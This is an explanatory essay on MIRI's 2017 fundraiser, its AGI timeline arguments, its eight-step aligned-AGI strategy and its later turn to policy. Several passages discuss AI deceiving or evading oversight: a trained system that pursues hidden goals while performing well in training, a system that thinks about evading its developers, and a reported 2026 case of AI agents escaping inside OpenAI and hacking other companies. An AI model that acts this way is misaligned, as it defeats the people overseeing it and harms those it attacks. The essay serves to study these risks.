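# MIRI's 2017 fundraiser and its plans for growth, engineering research and shorter AI timelines

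## What MIRI was in 2017 and why it expected AGI sooner

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, whose stated mission is to ensure that smarter-than-human AI has a positive impact on the world. On 1 December 2017, MIRI (2017) opened a fundraiser to pay for about ten new research staff over the next two years, most of them software engineers. Until then it had been a small group doing mostly mathematics. One reason for the change was that its senior staff had come to think artificial general intelligence was more likely to arrive soon than they had previously thought, as MIRI told its supporters that April in *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017).

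Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can reason and act across the full range of tasks humans can do. "Timelines" are estimates of when someone will build one, given as probabilities over dates. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. MIRI thought alignment might need years of concentrated work before AGI arrived, so shorter timelines would mean less time for that work.

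Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its present name in 2013. In 2017 he was a senior researcher there. Nate Soares, the executive director, set its strategy and was responsible for the ideas in the April update. Malo Bourgon, the chief operating officer, had taken over staff management so that Soares could do more research. Rob Bensinger handled much of its public communication.

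MIRI had two research agendas. Agent foundations, begun in 2014, is mathematical work on how an agent should reason and make decisions when it is part of its environment. Standard theory treats the two as separate, like a chess player and the board. But a real AI system runs on hardware inside the world it reasons about, and it may have to predict systems that resemble it or trust a successor smarter than itself. The other agenda, "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems" (AAMLS), is about aligning systems that resemble present machine learning. Jessica Taylor, Yudkowsky and two colleagues wrote it in 2016.

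Of the two, MIRI had, by its own ratings, made much less progress on AAMLS, the research that shorter timelines would make more urgent. On a scale from 1 (limited progress) to 5 (sizable), it gave itself a 5 for both 2015 and 2016 in the area that included logical uncertainty, which studies how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. It filed most AAMLS work under "error tolerance", which scored 1 in both years, and "value specification", which scored 1 in 2015 and 2 in 2016. Soares expected a 1 for each in 2017.

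### The April claim and its evidence

The fundraising post contains no argument for shorter timelines. MIRI instead referred readers to the April update and to Yudkowsky's 13 October 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*.

The April claim was milder than its later reputation. MIRI's researchers had no consensus on timelines, and their combined estimate gave a "medium-to-high probability" that AGI would not arrive by 2035. On average, they thought AGI before 2035 had a "moderately higher" probability than they had a year or two earlier. MIRI published no figures. Its wording would fit a rise from 25 to 35 per cent or from 40 to 50, but not a belief that AGI would very probably arrive before 2035.

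MIRI listed four pieces of evidence and called the list far from exhaustive. The first was that AI research had become more exciting and better funded, which would draw more top talent into it. This is plausible, but the effect would be slow. A student who chose the field in 2017 might do original work by the early 2020s, which leaves a decade or so before 2035. The argument also depends on the field having been short of talent, when it may have been short of ideas or computing power. And only unexpected growth should change a forecast, so anyone who in 2015 already expected funding to increase had no reason to count it again in 2017.

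MIRI also noted that DeepMind, OpenAI and FAIR (Facebook's AI laboratory) all named AGI as their goal, and that researchers had become more open to thinking about general intelligence. A declared goal affects hiring and projects, but it is little evidence of how hard the goal is. The openness is even weaker evidence, since it partly reflects what researchers can say without embarrassment. Six months later, Yudkowsky argued that most talk about AGI being far away or near was not based on a model of future progress. If he was right, a change in how researchers talked about AGI should not have changed MIRI's timelines much either.

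The update also mentioned "much clearer external signs of profitability" at groups associated with AGI, without naming a company or a sum. Profit matters mainly because a profitable laboratory can survive a fall in enthusiasm. Earlier falls in enthusiasm for AI had each set the field back by years. Signs of profitability are therefore mostly evidence against very long timelines, in which funding collapses and progress stalls, and weaker evidence that AGI will arrive in any particular decade.

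Those three points are all about effort. The fourth, AlphaGo, was about the technology itself. AlphaGo is the DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in March 2016. MIRI's inference, spelled out, runs like this:

1. Strong play in Go depends on recognising patterns that experts cannot write down as rules, and people had expected the game to resist computers for longer.
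2. DeepMind used relatively general algorithms and a great deal of computing power, without a large conceptual advance over known techniques.
3. In a few months, the method went from being unable to beat the weakest professionals in standard play to dominating the strongest.
4. So a task that had looked as if it needed new ideas turned out to need mostly scale.
5. Other human abilities may therefore also need fewer new ideas than people had assumed.
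6. If fewer breakthroughs stand between the present and AGI, it will probably come earlier.

The argument depends most on step 5. Go has exact rules, a clear winner and as many practice games as a computer can play, and most human work has none of these. AlphaGo's success could simply mean that Go was easier than people thought. Yudkowsky noted that when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, the world learned more about chess than about intelligence. He read AlphaGo differently, because its design looked like fairly general techniques applied to a special case. He also took it as a sign that the learning done by the human cortex is easier to match than he had thought. But he granted that anyone could argue the opposite, and that nobody knew whether a computer Go champion would come ten years before AGI or fifty.

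A sceptic could accept the first four steps and still hold that general intelligence needs something closer to explicit concepts and causal models than the pattern recognition of neural networks. The Go result lowers the estimate of how many ideas are missing but doesn't establish the number, so "moderately higher" seems about right.

MIRI drew two conclusions from the shift. If AGI came soon, few important new groups would have time to form, so existing groups would have more influence and MIRI's relations with them would matter more. It aimed its outreach at OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder, and it had a joint research project under way with DeepMind. MIRI also concluded that an early AGI would probably share features with the machine learning systems of 2017, and that some lines of research would no longer pay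 off in time. MIRI said it had already been moving in both directions and would now do so faster and with more confidence.

### The fire alarm argument

Yudkowsky's essay starts with an experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley ran in 1968, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke seeped into the room. Students sitting alone reacted 75 per cent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky took this to mean that people in a group hold back because they fear looking foolish, even when they can see the smoke. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it makes leaving the building socially safe because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it. He predicted that no event would do the same for AGI. Every sign short of a running AGI would remain open to dispute,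 and people who waited for a clear one would wait until it was too late to help much.

Yudkowsky spent much of the essay disputing confident claims that AGI was decades away. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, two years before they flew. Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran one. Yudkowsky argued that these were the people closest to the work, and that anyone further from it knows even less about how near the leading project is. He also argued that the present difficulty of the research is a poor guide because tools improve so fast. He thought a single graduate student could do in a week what the whole field of neural networks could barely do five years before.

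He also described a conference panel at which most of the eminent researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive achievement that they were very confident could not happen within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a robot that empties a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other named a score of 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, a test in which a program must use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. The best score was then between 50 and 60 per cent, and within months a paper reported about 70, still below the level the panellist had named. Yudkowsky argued from the silence that people who cannot say what is impossible within two years have little basis for ruling things out over thirty.

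Yudkowsky's argument supports a wider spread of probability over when AGI will arrive, not a particular date. Someone who had been sure that AGI was fifty years away should move some probability to earlier years and some to later ones. Yudkowsky allowed that "fifty years" might turn out to be true of AGI, just as some people had called powered flight decades away when it really was. His historical cases are also all technologies that did arrive, and a list of technologies that experts called imminent but that never arrived would support the opposite conclusion.

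A reader on LessWrong, the forum where the essay also appeared, explained the mathematics with a twenty-sided die. Someone who rolls until a 1 comes up is always right to expect twenty more rolls, even just before the last one. If AGI has a constant 1-in-20 chance of arriving each year, the expected wait is always twenty years, and the chance that it doesn't arrive in the eighteen years from 2017 to 2035 is (19/20)^18, or about 40 per cent. Another reader, who thought AGI was further off than Yudkowsky did, objected that he gave ordinary evidence too little weight. A secret laboratory might already have a powerful system, but the lack of any sign of one is still some evidence that none exists.

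### What other researchers thought

MIRI's view can be compared with the survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017). In May and June 2016 they wrote to all 1,634 people who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, two of the main venues for machine learning research, and 352 (21 per cent) replied. Most of these gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The averaged forecast was a 10 per cent chance within 9 years and a 50 per cent chance within 45, or by about 2061.

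Interpolating between the survey's two points gives a probability of over 20 per cent by 2035. The average forecast therefore put the chance that the milestone would not come by then at nearly 80 per cent, which MIRI's phrase "medium-to-high probability" could also describe. The survey's definition is also more demanding than most definitions of AGI, which should make its dates later. Going by the published wording alone, MIRI in April 2017 may have expected AGI only slightly sooner than the field did.

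It is unclear how much the survey average means, because the answers depended on how the question was framed. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when labour would be fully automated, meaning that machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. The two questions are close to equivalent, yet the 50 per cent date for this one was 122 years away. Forecasts also varied by region, with respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expecting high-level machine intelligence in 30 years and those from North America in 74. Citation counts and seniority did not predict respondents' forecasts.

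Yudkowsky took the gap between the answers to the two questions as proof that the researchers were giving estimates they had no way to make. A reader suggested instead that the people asked about full automation had first estimated dates for several individual occupations, then given a later date for "all occupations" than for any of them in order to be consistent. Someone familiar with the survey confirmed the order of the questions. The first reader still thought the answers showed that few people had given the subject five minutes' thought.

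Over the next two years, the field's timelines did not shorten as MIRI's had. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a follow-up survey conducted in late 2019, found a 50 per cent date of 2060. Among the few respondents who had also answered in 2016, the date moved from 2062 to 2076, though a change of that size in so small a group could be chance.

### Who gains from a short timeline

MIRI also had a financial interest in short timelines. An organisation that works on the dangers of AGI can ask for more money if AGI is close, and so can a company that hopes to build it. Ambitious technological forecasts have attracted funding before. Henry Markram said in 2009 that a simulated human brain was possible within ten years, and his Human Brain Project later won a commitment of more than a billion euros from Europe, but the simulation did not arrive. Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, begun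 in 1982, frightened American firms and the Pentagon into starting large programmes of their own before it wound down with its main goals unmet. Secrecy makes such claims harder to check, because outsiders have to take the best reasons for expecting AGI soon on trust if those reasons are too dangerous to publish. MIRI was about to keep much of its new research private, partly for fear of hastening AGI, and it said its list of evidence was incomplete.

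A motive to exaggerate makes a statement weaker evidence, but it doesn't make the statement false. Some people also had a reason to understate, since a professor who called AGI imminent in 2017 risked looking naive. MIRI's documents don't read much like hype either. In its fundraiser, MIRI stressed the chance that AGI would not come by 2035, and in December it told its long-standing supporters that this might be a better year than usual to fund other projects. The concern about exaggeration applies more strongly to how MIRI chose its evidence, since it listed four items that point towards shorter timelines and none that point the other way.

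### The estimate in late 2026

Assessments of the researchers' forecasts have changed over time. In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey and judged the experts' predictions "just right" overall. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

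Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formally validating the result could take several years. Todd had been more optimistic about AI progress than most, but had given only a 7 per cent chance of this happening by the end of 2027.

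Shorter-range forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared median predictions with results at the end of 2025. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the forecast was 40 per cent and the result was 40.7 per cent. The only large error was on a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 20 points too low. Todd also found that most forecasters had correctly expected little effect on employment and GDP so far, so fast progress on tests does not establish when machines will do most human work.

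Todd's account supports the reasoning MIRI drew from AlphaGo. The methods behind recent progress (larger training runs, reinforcement learning, more computation when answering, and software that lets models act as agents) have all kept working as developers scaled them up. MIRI's point about existing groups has held up less well, since Anthropic, which by Todd's figures was earning about $65 billion a year in September 2026, did not exist in 2017. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, however, so MIRI was partly right about which people to get to know.

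Forecasts of when AGI will arrive still differ widely. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, now expects it in two to three years, according to Kanchwala in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. By AGI he means a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. In April he had called it very likely within five years, and in June he said three to five, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). A panel of experts and superforecasters polled in April and May gave a median of 2050, according to Lee (2026) in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. For that forecast, AGI meant a system that outdoes the top tenth of experts at 90 per cent of non-physical work, for no more than five times the cost of a human.

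Yudkowsky expected this kind of disagreement to last until the end, and so far it has, but he was wrong about who would be on each side. He imagined the heads of major AI groups still writing articles against alarm while a few nervous sceptics suggested "15 years". Hassabis, who attended that panel, is now among those giving the shortest timelines. As for MIRI's own estimate, the chance of reaching 2035 without AGI is small on Hassabis's forecast and still better than even on the panel's. The April update gave neither a number nor a definition of AGI, so it may still be unclear in 2035 how good the estimate was.

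## The eight-step strategy that the work was meant to serve

At the end of the fundraising post, MIRI explained how it hoped its research would help bring about a good future. Its method was to start from the outcome it wanted and ask for the likeliest way that outcome could come about. It then asked the same question about the answer, and kept going until it reached something people could do today. MIRI called this backchaining. Leaving out what it called "a large number of subtleties", the chain runs:

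1. Humanity works out what the best long-run future would be and brings it about.
2. To do that, it needs a stable period in which people can gain the knowledge and abilities to decide well.
3. Before that, the acute risk period must end. This is the time during which AGI or another technology could cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction.
4. To end it, someone uses a risk-mitigating technology.
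5. The likeliest way to get this technology soon enough is to develop it with AGI systems that carry out limited tasks.
6. This requires "minimal aligned AGI", an aligned AGI with only the capabilities needed to end the acute risk period.
7. Two things would make such a system possible: (a) an "operationally adequate" project, meaning a careful and well-run one, has a lead in AGI, and (b) its developers understand in detail how their system works.
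8. For developers to understand it that well, researchers must steer early towards AGI designs that are easy to understand and align.

### The reasoning behind each step

MIRI said only that the long-run future should be good for all sentient beings, because it thought nobody could yet say much with confidence about which future would be best. It warned that anyone who rushed to lock in one vision would probably make catastrophic mistakes in both the vision and its execution. A stable period would remove the need to rush, but MIRI did not explain who would keep it stable or how people would decide that it was over.

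The acute risk period has to end first because people would otherwise make irreversible decisions under time pressure, which MIRI expected to go catastrophically badly. But the decision to end the period would also be made under time pressure, and stopping everyone else from building a dangerous AGI could be as hard to undo as the decisions it was supposed to postpone.

MIRI thought several future technologies could end the risk period but named none, so this step is the hardest to assess. Years later Yudkowsky gave the example of self-replicating nanomachines that melt every GPU, the type of chip that AI systems run on. He chose it to show how powerful the technology would have to be, and said he wouldn't do it. He had in mind something else, which he did not name, that would be easier to align but was also far outside what is politically acceptable.

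MIRI expected AGI to arrive before any other technology that could do the job. It also thought that anyone who could use early AGI safely at all could automate a fairly small set of science and engineering tasks that would be enough. MIRI presented most of the other steps as requirements, but it called using AGI only the "likeliest" way to get the technology in time, which leaves room for alternatives such as governments agreeing not to build AGI.

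In "minimal aligned AGI", "minimal" describes the system's capabilities. MIRI added a correction to the post because the phrase is easy to misread as "minimally aligned". Bensinger explained that developers should make alignment their top priority, over-engineer the system for safety, and give it only the bare minimum of capabilities. MIRI expected alignment to be very difficult and thought every extra capability would make it harder. Bensinger's standard example of a limited task was placing two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate. This requires superhuman biotechnology but very little knowledge of what humans value.

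But the bare minimum may still be a lot if the task is to stop every other AGI project in the world. Even a narrow task has side effects. Bensinger suggested an AGI that thinks only about a small volume of space, and a reader replied that one building nanotechnology inside a one-metre cube would at least give off waste heat on the scale of a nuclear weapon. Bensinger answered that developers could keep the system only slightly superhuman, put the cube in Antarctica and watch for waste products. He argued that waste would be easier to guard against than a system thinking about how to evade its developers.

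MIRI wanted developers to understand their system well enough to give a reasonable account of what all of its AGI-level computation is for, much as a security engineer can explain why a program has no unforeseen vulnerabilities. Developers should also write down and check every basic assumption behind that account, and allow only changes that keep the system understandable. Nobody had shown that a system powerful enough to be AGI could meet this standard.

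Finally, MIRI thought developers would need years to align most kinds of AGI after building them, and a project with rivals close behind might not have that long. So the leading developers would have to know which designs were suitable before any AGI existed, and choose them early even if others worked better.

### Explaining a success and predicting one

MIRI assumed that the future had gone well and asked for the most plausible explanation. That explanation can still be very unlikely, so MIRI was not predicting that all this would happen. Suppose, for illustration, that this path has a 3 per cent chance of working and that all other paths to a good outcome have a combined 2 per cent chance. This path would then account for 60 per cent of the chance of a good outcome, but it would still have a 97 per cent chance of failing.

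Long chains also lose probability quickly. If 7a and 7b count separately, there are nine steps. The chance of the whole chain is the chance of the earliest step in time, multiplied by the chance of each later step given that all the earlier ones have happened. Again as an illustration:

| Chance of each step, given the ones before it | Chance of all nine |
|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 39 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 13 per cent |
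| 50 per cent | 0.2 per cent |

MIRI gave no such numbers, and the real ones would differ from step to step. For example, developers who had chosen an understandable design would be much more likely to understand their system, so the number for that step might be high.

The multiplication also matters for deciding what to work on. Doubling the chance of one step doubles the chance of the whole chain, but the total stays close to zero if another step is nearly impossible. MIRI planned to work on designs that can be aligned. It said no existing project was adequate to use them, though it saw ways that some could become adequate. It called the chain its "mainline" scenario and considered other paths less likely but still worth more of the world's resources.

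MIRI itself worked only on the last step. It looked for gaps in the field's understanding of reasoning and decision-making, hoping to become less confused about which designs can be aligned and to share what it learned with leading developers. Bensinger stressed this in response to a reader's map of AI safety plans, in which he thought most of the boxes labelled as MIRI's strategy were wrong. He distinguished an organisation's strategy from its strategic outlook, which includes things it hopes somebody will do. MIRI was not trying to build AGI, for instance. An outlook can also include helpful events that nobody can do much to bring about, such as a collapse of interest in AI that gives safety researchers more time.

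### What an adequate project would need

MIRI promised in the post to say more about what makes a project operationally adequate. Yudkowsky had written about this that November for an AI researcher who asked him what a good project would look like, but MIRI published his answer only four and a half years later, as *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022). It describes several levels of performance for each requirement. The table gives the lowest level and the one Yudkowsky considered adequate.

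| Dimension | Token | Adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Nobody in control opposes the very idea of aligning AGI | Everyone in command, including the board, understands how difficult and dangerous alignment is |
| Research closure | Researchers can keep a discovery secret at moderate personal cost | Everyone agrees with secrecy, and staff see only what they need |
| Operational security | Strangers can't wander through the building | Major governments can't steal the code unnoticed without an unusual effort |
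| Commitment to the common good | Leaders don't openly praise dictatorship with themselves in charge | Leaders have an explicit long-run goal like "coherent extrapolated volition" and put not destroying humanity first |
| Alignment mindset | Some leaders vaguely understand that an AI won't automatically do what they want | A technical lead who can invent deep new safety measures has almost unlimited influence |
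| Resources | Enough money, talent and computing power to attract more | A two-year lead over everyone else |

Coherent extrapolated volition is Yudkowsky's term for, roughly, what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. His requirement is in some tension with the fundraising post, where MIRI said very little is known about which long-run outcomes are desirable.

The security requirements are strict because Yudkowsky expected a dangerous period of at least a year. During that time, the developers would not yet be able to align their AGI well enough to use it to stop other projects, but anyone who got the code could remove the safeguards, run it at full power and destroy the world. Even a leak of the main ideas might let a rival build an unaligned AGI with a tenth of the labour.

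Yudkowsky wrote that there were "literally zero" good projects to join. He thought DeepMind was the obvious candidate for a project with adequate resources. He guessed that it "might be possible to save the Earth" if DeepMind also sealed off part of its research, put that part under trustworthy command, improved its security and somehow acquired the right mindset. He thought OpenAI was further behind in several ways. He considered OpenAI's safety research significantly better than DeepMind's, but thought it still didn't apply to serious AGI.

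The alignment mindset is the hardest requirement to meet and the hardest for an outsider to check. Yudkowsky argued that people who lack it usually can't recognise it in others, and that there are no clear instructions for acquiring it. He wrote that in practice a new project would have to trust him or Soares, and that the only other person he would consider as technical lead was the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He may have been right about how rare the skill was, but a funder or a government has little evidence to judge by when only a few people can apply the standard and those people say they meet it themselves.

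Recent events suggest that leading companies' security is still far from adequate. Yudkowsky was mostly worried about people stealing code, but in 2026 the AI systems escaped on their own. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May, soon reached the internet and began hacking other companies in July.

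### Objections to one project ending the risk period

Yudkowsky expected the first aligned AGI to be too limited to defend against a true superintelligence. Its operators would therefore have to stop anyone else from building one, and would end up with a veto over every powerful use of AGI. He admitted that this was dangerous. If those in command refused to give digital minds civil rights, for example, he thought the result could be much worse than human extinction.

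Mitchell Porter, a reader on LessWrong, objected that this strategy amounts to taking over the world first and deciding what to do with it later, and that it relies on flawed humans using superintelligence for a long time without making a disastrous mistake. Porter preferred to work out the theory of coherent extrapolated volition before AGI arrives and publish it widely, so that whoever builds AGI first already knows what to do with it.

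Bensinger replied that he might support this if he were confident that AGI was more than 200 years away. But he thought it could be 8 or 25 years away, and that getting such a theory to work would take decades of experience with actual AGI systems. He also rejected the comparison with conquest. He argued that the universe has more than enough resources for everyone, and that the group that ends the danger need not impose its own values on the future. He accepted that the risks and moral hazards were serious. His answer is fairly strong on timing but weaker on power, because nobody could force the group to keep its promises once it had the only AGI.

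Another objection came from the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, who argued in the comments on Yudkowsky's document that an AGI that learns human values might be easier to build than one that does a limited task safely. Her reasoning was that "the utility function of a given agent" may have a short mathematical definition, while "without undesirable side effects" hides a great deal of complexity. Yudkowsky answered that humans don't have a known utility function, and that developers would have to infer what people want in situations far outside their data, from human raters whom the AI could fool. Bensinger conceded that the limited task might be harder. He still preferred it, because he thought a rushed attempt at human values that came out 95 per cent right could lead to far more suffering than a rushed attempt at a narrow task.

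By late 2021 Yudkowsky had come to doubt that anyone could carry out this part of the plan. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he said that even a handful of cooperating projects could not stop someone else from building AGI and killing everyone "3 months or 2 years later", and that a few major governments could do so only if they were willing to start nuclear wars over it. He blamed technical difficulties more than a lack of cooperation.

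### How well developers understand their systems

MIRI wanted developers to know how their system breaks problems down, what each part is doing and how the parts interact. Anthropic's interpretability team long had a similar goal, to decompose neural networks into understandable components and describe how these combine to produce behaviour. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) announced that the team now puts more effort into safety work that can pay off within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce. The team has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic uses these tools to monitor its models, but they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

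Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) described it as a move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" and towards solving practical problems directly. Difficulty is only one reason for these changes. Lindsey also cited a growing need to investigate actual misbehaviour, and a concern that models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes reading their output less useful. Still, two of the leading teams have turned away from the kind of understanding that MIRI thought necessary, while the systems have become much more capable.

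Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, is more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), he argues that researchers can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. He gives the example of an older image model in which almost none of the last layer's neurons made sense. After ordinary changes to the architecture, 99 to 100 per cent of them were easy to interpret, though the model's size and training data stayed the same. He presents this as a working hypothesis, and knowing what each neuron responds to is still far from explaining why a whole system is safe. But if he is right, some designs are much easier to understand than others, as MIRI assumed when it chose to work on steering towards such designs. Engineers found this one by accident, however, while trying to help deep networks learn.

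### From aligned AGI to an international halt

MIRI gave up most of this plan after its 2017 research directions failed. In 2022 Bensinger wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares were no longer focusing on alignment research, because the existing projects were progressing too slowly given how soon they expected AGI. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research. It wrote in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that it had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful about governments agreeing to halt frontier AI development for a very long time. Duleba (2024) wrote in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* that the aim was to convince major powers to shut that development down worldwide.

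MIRI had changed its mind because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of its staff more than they had expected, and because the public and policymakers took the risk of extinction more seriously than it had thought they would. Bourgon, by then chief executive, attended a US Senate forum that opened with Chuck Schumer asking the guests for their probability of a doomsday scenario. Bourgon thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan he knew of was even less likely to. The reasoning was the same as in 2017, but the conclusion was different. Not everyone at MIRI agreed with it, and one colleague argued that research was still MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term.

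MIRI still accepts the first three steps of the chain and wants the danger to end before humanity makes its largest decisions. In 2017 the plan was to end it with a technology developed by an aligned AGI. MIRI now wants an international agreement instead, which it has drafted (MIRI 2025) and which would depend on monitoring AI chips. Governments would stop AGI first and alignment would come later, reversing the 2017 order. Yudkowsky and Soares would even leave alignment to future people with enhanced intelligence.

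The two men have also dropped the idea that a sufficiently careful project could succeed on its own. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone will die. MIRI still supports a small amount of alignment research, but its projected 2026 budget allocated $3.2 million to outreach and $2.3 million to research, which includes most of its governance work.

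On MIRI's current view, a halt would have to come soon to be useful. Soares, now its president, thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left, according to Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*. A halt would also need China's support, and MIRI keeps a memo, last updated in October 2026, of statements in which Chinese officials and other prominent figures show interest in global AI governance. Such statements make an agreement more plausible, but a government can make them without conceding much, and agreeing to inspections of its chips would be a much larger concession.

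## The turn to engineering research and what came of it

MIRI's role was to look for AGI designs that developers could understand and align, and in 2017 it began to do this by writing software. It told donors little about the work. In April, MIRI described it as "very preliminary and exploratory" and said it would stay private at least until late 2017. MIRI wanted engineers who could quickly build and test safety ideas related to machine learning. In December, it asked for engineers to implement experiments, preferably people with machine learning experience, and warned in a footnote that "most things tried don't work".

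In November 2018, Soares (2018) said more about the research in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, but still withheld the technical details. The ideas came from Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Benya Fallenstein, who had begun a forerunner of the work about three years earlier.

### New foundations for optimisation

The most ambitious aim was to replace gradient descent, the method behind nearly all modern machine learning. In gradient descent, a computer measures how wrong a model's answers are, adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. The resulting model can work very well without anyone knowing how it works. MIRI wanted a method that was as broadly applicable but transparent and easier to align from the start. Soares wrote that the new algorithms would not be classifying pictures of cats any time soon, and MIRI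 did not expect them to match existing methods on speed or ease of use.

MIRI also hoped to find parts of cognition that people could understand as cognition, without returning to the hand-written rules of early AI. It ran experiments on alignment problems that it considered deeper than any that researchers had previously put into a computational environment.

MIRI wrote much of the code in Haskell, a programming language in which programs are built from mathematical functions. Before a Haskell program runs, the computer checks that its parts fit together, using "types" that describe what each part takes in and gives out. In type theory, the branch of logic behind this, a type can also express a mathematical statement, and a program of that type is a proof of that statement. So MIRI's engineers could get a clear answer to questions like "did my code type-check?" or "do we have a proof?" But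 a proof only establishes the statement that someone chose to write down, and most of the difficulty was in choosing the right statement.

### Deconfusion

Soares said the point of this work was "deconfusion", which he defined roughly as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example was infinity. When he was ten, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity and what would happen if you subtracted infinity from both sides, which seems to give 8 = 0. He thought the best mathematicians of 1700 had been just as confused. By twenty he was no longer confused, although he was a worse mathematician than they were, because he could learn the coherent concepts that later mathematicians such as Georg Cantor had worked out.

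Soares believed that ideas like "optimisation", and "aiming" an AI at a task, were still as unclear as infinity had once been. For example, nobody needs to worry that AlphaGo will take over the world, partly because it reasons only about a Go board. An AGI would reason about the real world, but Soares couldn't say exactly what that means. A hunter-gatherer who wrongly thinks the forest is full of spirits is still reasoning about the real world, while a chess program with a perfect model of the board is not. Until someone can explain the difference, part of the alignment problem can't be stated precisely.

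Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, said that MIRI's efforts would strike her as "mostly inane" without the concept of deconfusion, but that with it she thought MIRI was going straight for the critical problem. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, found that supporters of MIRI's older mathematical research had been vague about how it would lead to aligned AI. They noted that deconfusion doesn't require a finished theory, since being much less confused might be enough to help. That makes the goal easier to reach but success harder to confirm, especially since a researcher can feel less confused without being so. Soares conceded that the evidence for progress was mostly abstract argument, with only weak support from working demonstrations.

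MIRI thought engineers could now help because the new work seemed to "give out its own guideposts". In agent foundations, the only way it had known to speed up research was to hire an unusual kind of mathematician, whose taste in problems had to match its own very closely. With the new directions, it could build software to test its intuitions, and it believed it understood the area well enough to hire less selectively. Soares asked for people as capable as a high-end Google programmer. They didn't need a PhD, research experience or a background in machine learning, though MIRI had been particularly keen on machine learning backgrounds a year earlier. This was a reasonable case for hiring engineers, provided the guideposts were reliable, since more engineers would also speed up work on a wrong approach.

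### Short timelines and a different kind of AI

The new work is hard to reconcile with MIRI's view of timelines. MIRI expected an early AGI to resemble existing machine learning, the kind of system AAMLS was for. In May 2016 MIRI (2016) had announced that half its research team (Patrick LaVictoire, Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor) would spend most of their time on AAMLS for at least a year. By July 2017 LaVictoire and Taylor had left, according to MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017). In its review of that year, MIRI (2018) said that it had reduced its focus on AAMLS, which had proved "less obviously tractable" than its other agendas, and that the researchers had moved on to other projects on good terms.

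Taylor, who led the agenda, gave a more detailed explanation in *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda*. She thought progress had been slow mainly because the problems were very hard. She and her colleagues had chosen them because they seemed important and plausibly solvable, whereas for agent foundations problems there was a strong intuition that a solution existed. One AAMLS problem was how to give a system goals about its environment instead of its reward signal, and she wasn't sure it even had a recognisable mathematical statement. She also admitted that she had mostly worked on other things while officially in charge, which made the official story "somewhat misleading". So the agenda got less of a trial than the 2016 announcement suggested, and its failure is only weak evidence that nobody could have made progress on it.

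MIRI's next large project moved away from machine learning. Soares argued that even major progress in making existing systems more robust would not be enough, because an AGI built on similar principles would be "too opaque to align in practice". He compared training an AI with evolution, which selected for spreading genes but produced people who want other things and use birth control. Gradient descent could likewise produce a system that performs well in training while pursuing goals its developers never intended.

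The comparison is a good reason not to judge a system by its behaviour in training alone, but a weaker reason to think that researchers could never learn to see what goals a trained system has. Interpretability teams have since found it very hard to explain such systems completely, which supports Soares, but they have also learned far more about them than anyone knew in 2018. A new foundation might not have solved the problem either. Any program that recognises cats must contain a great deal of detail about what cats look like, and a cleaner training method doesn't by itself make that detail easy to read.

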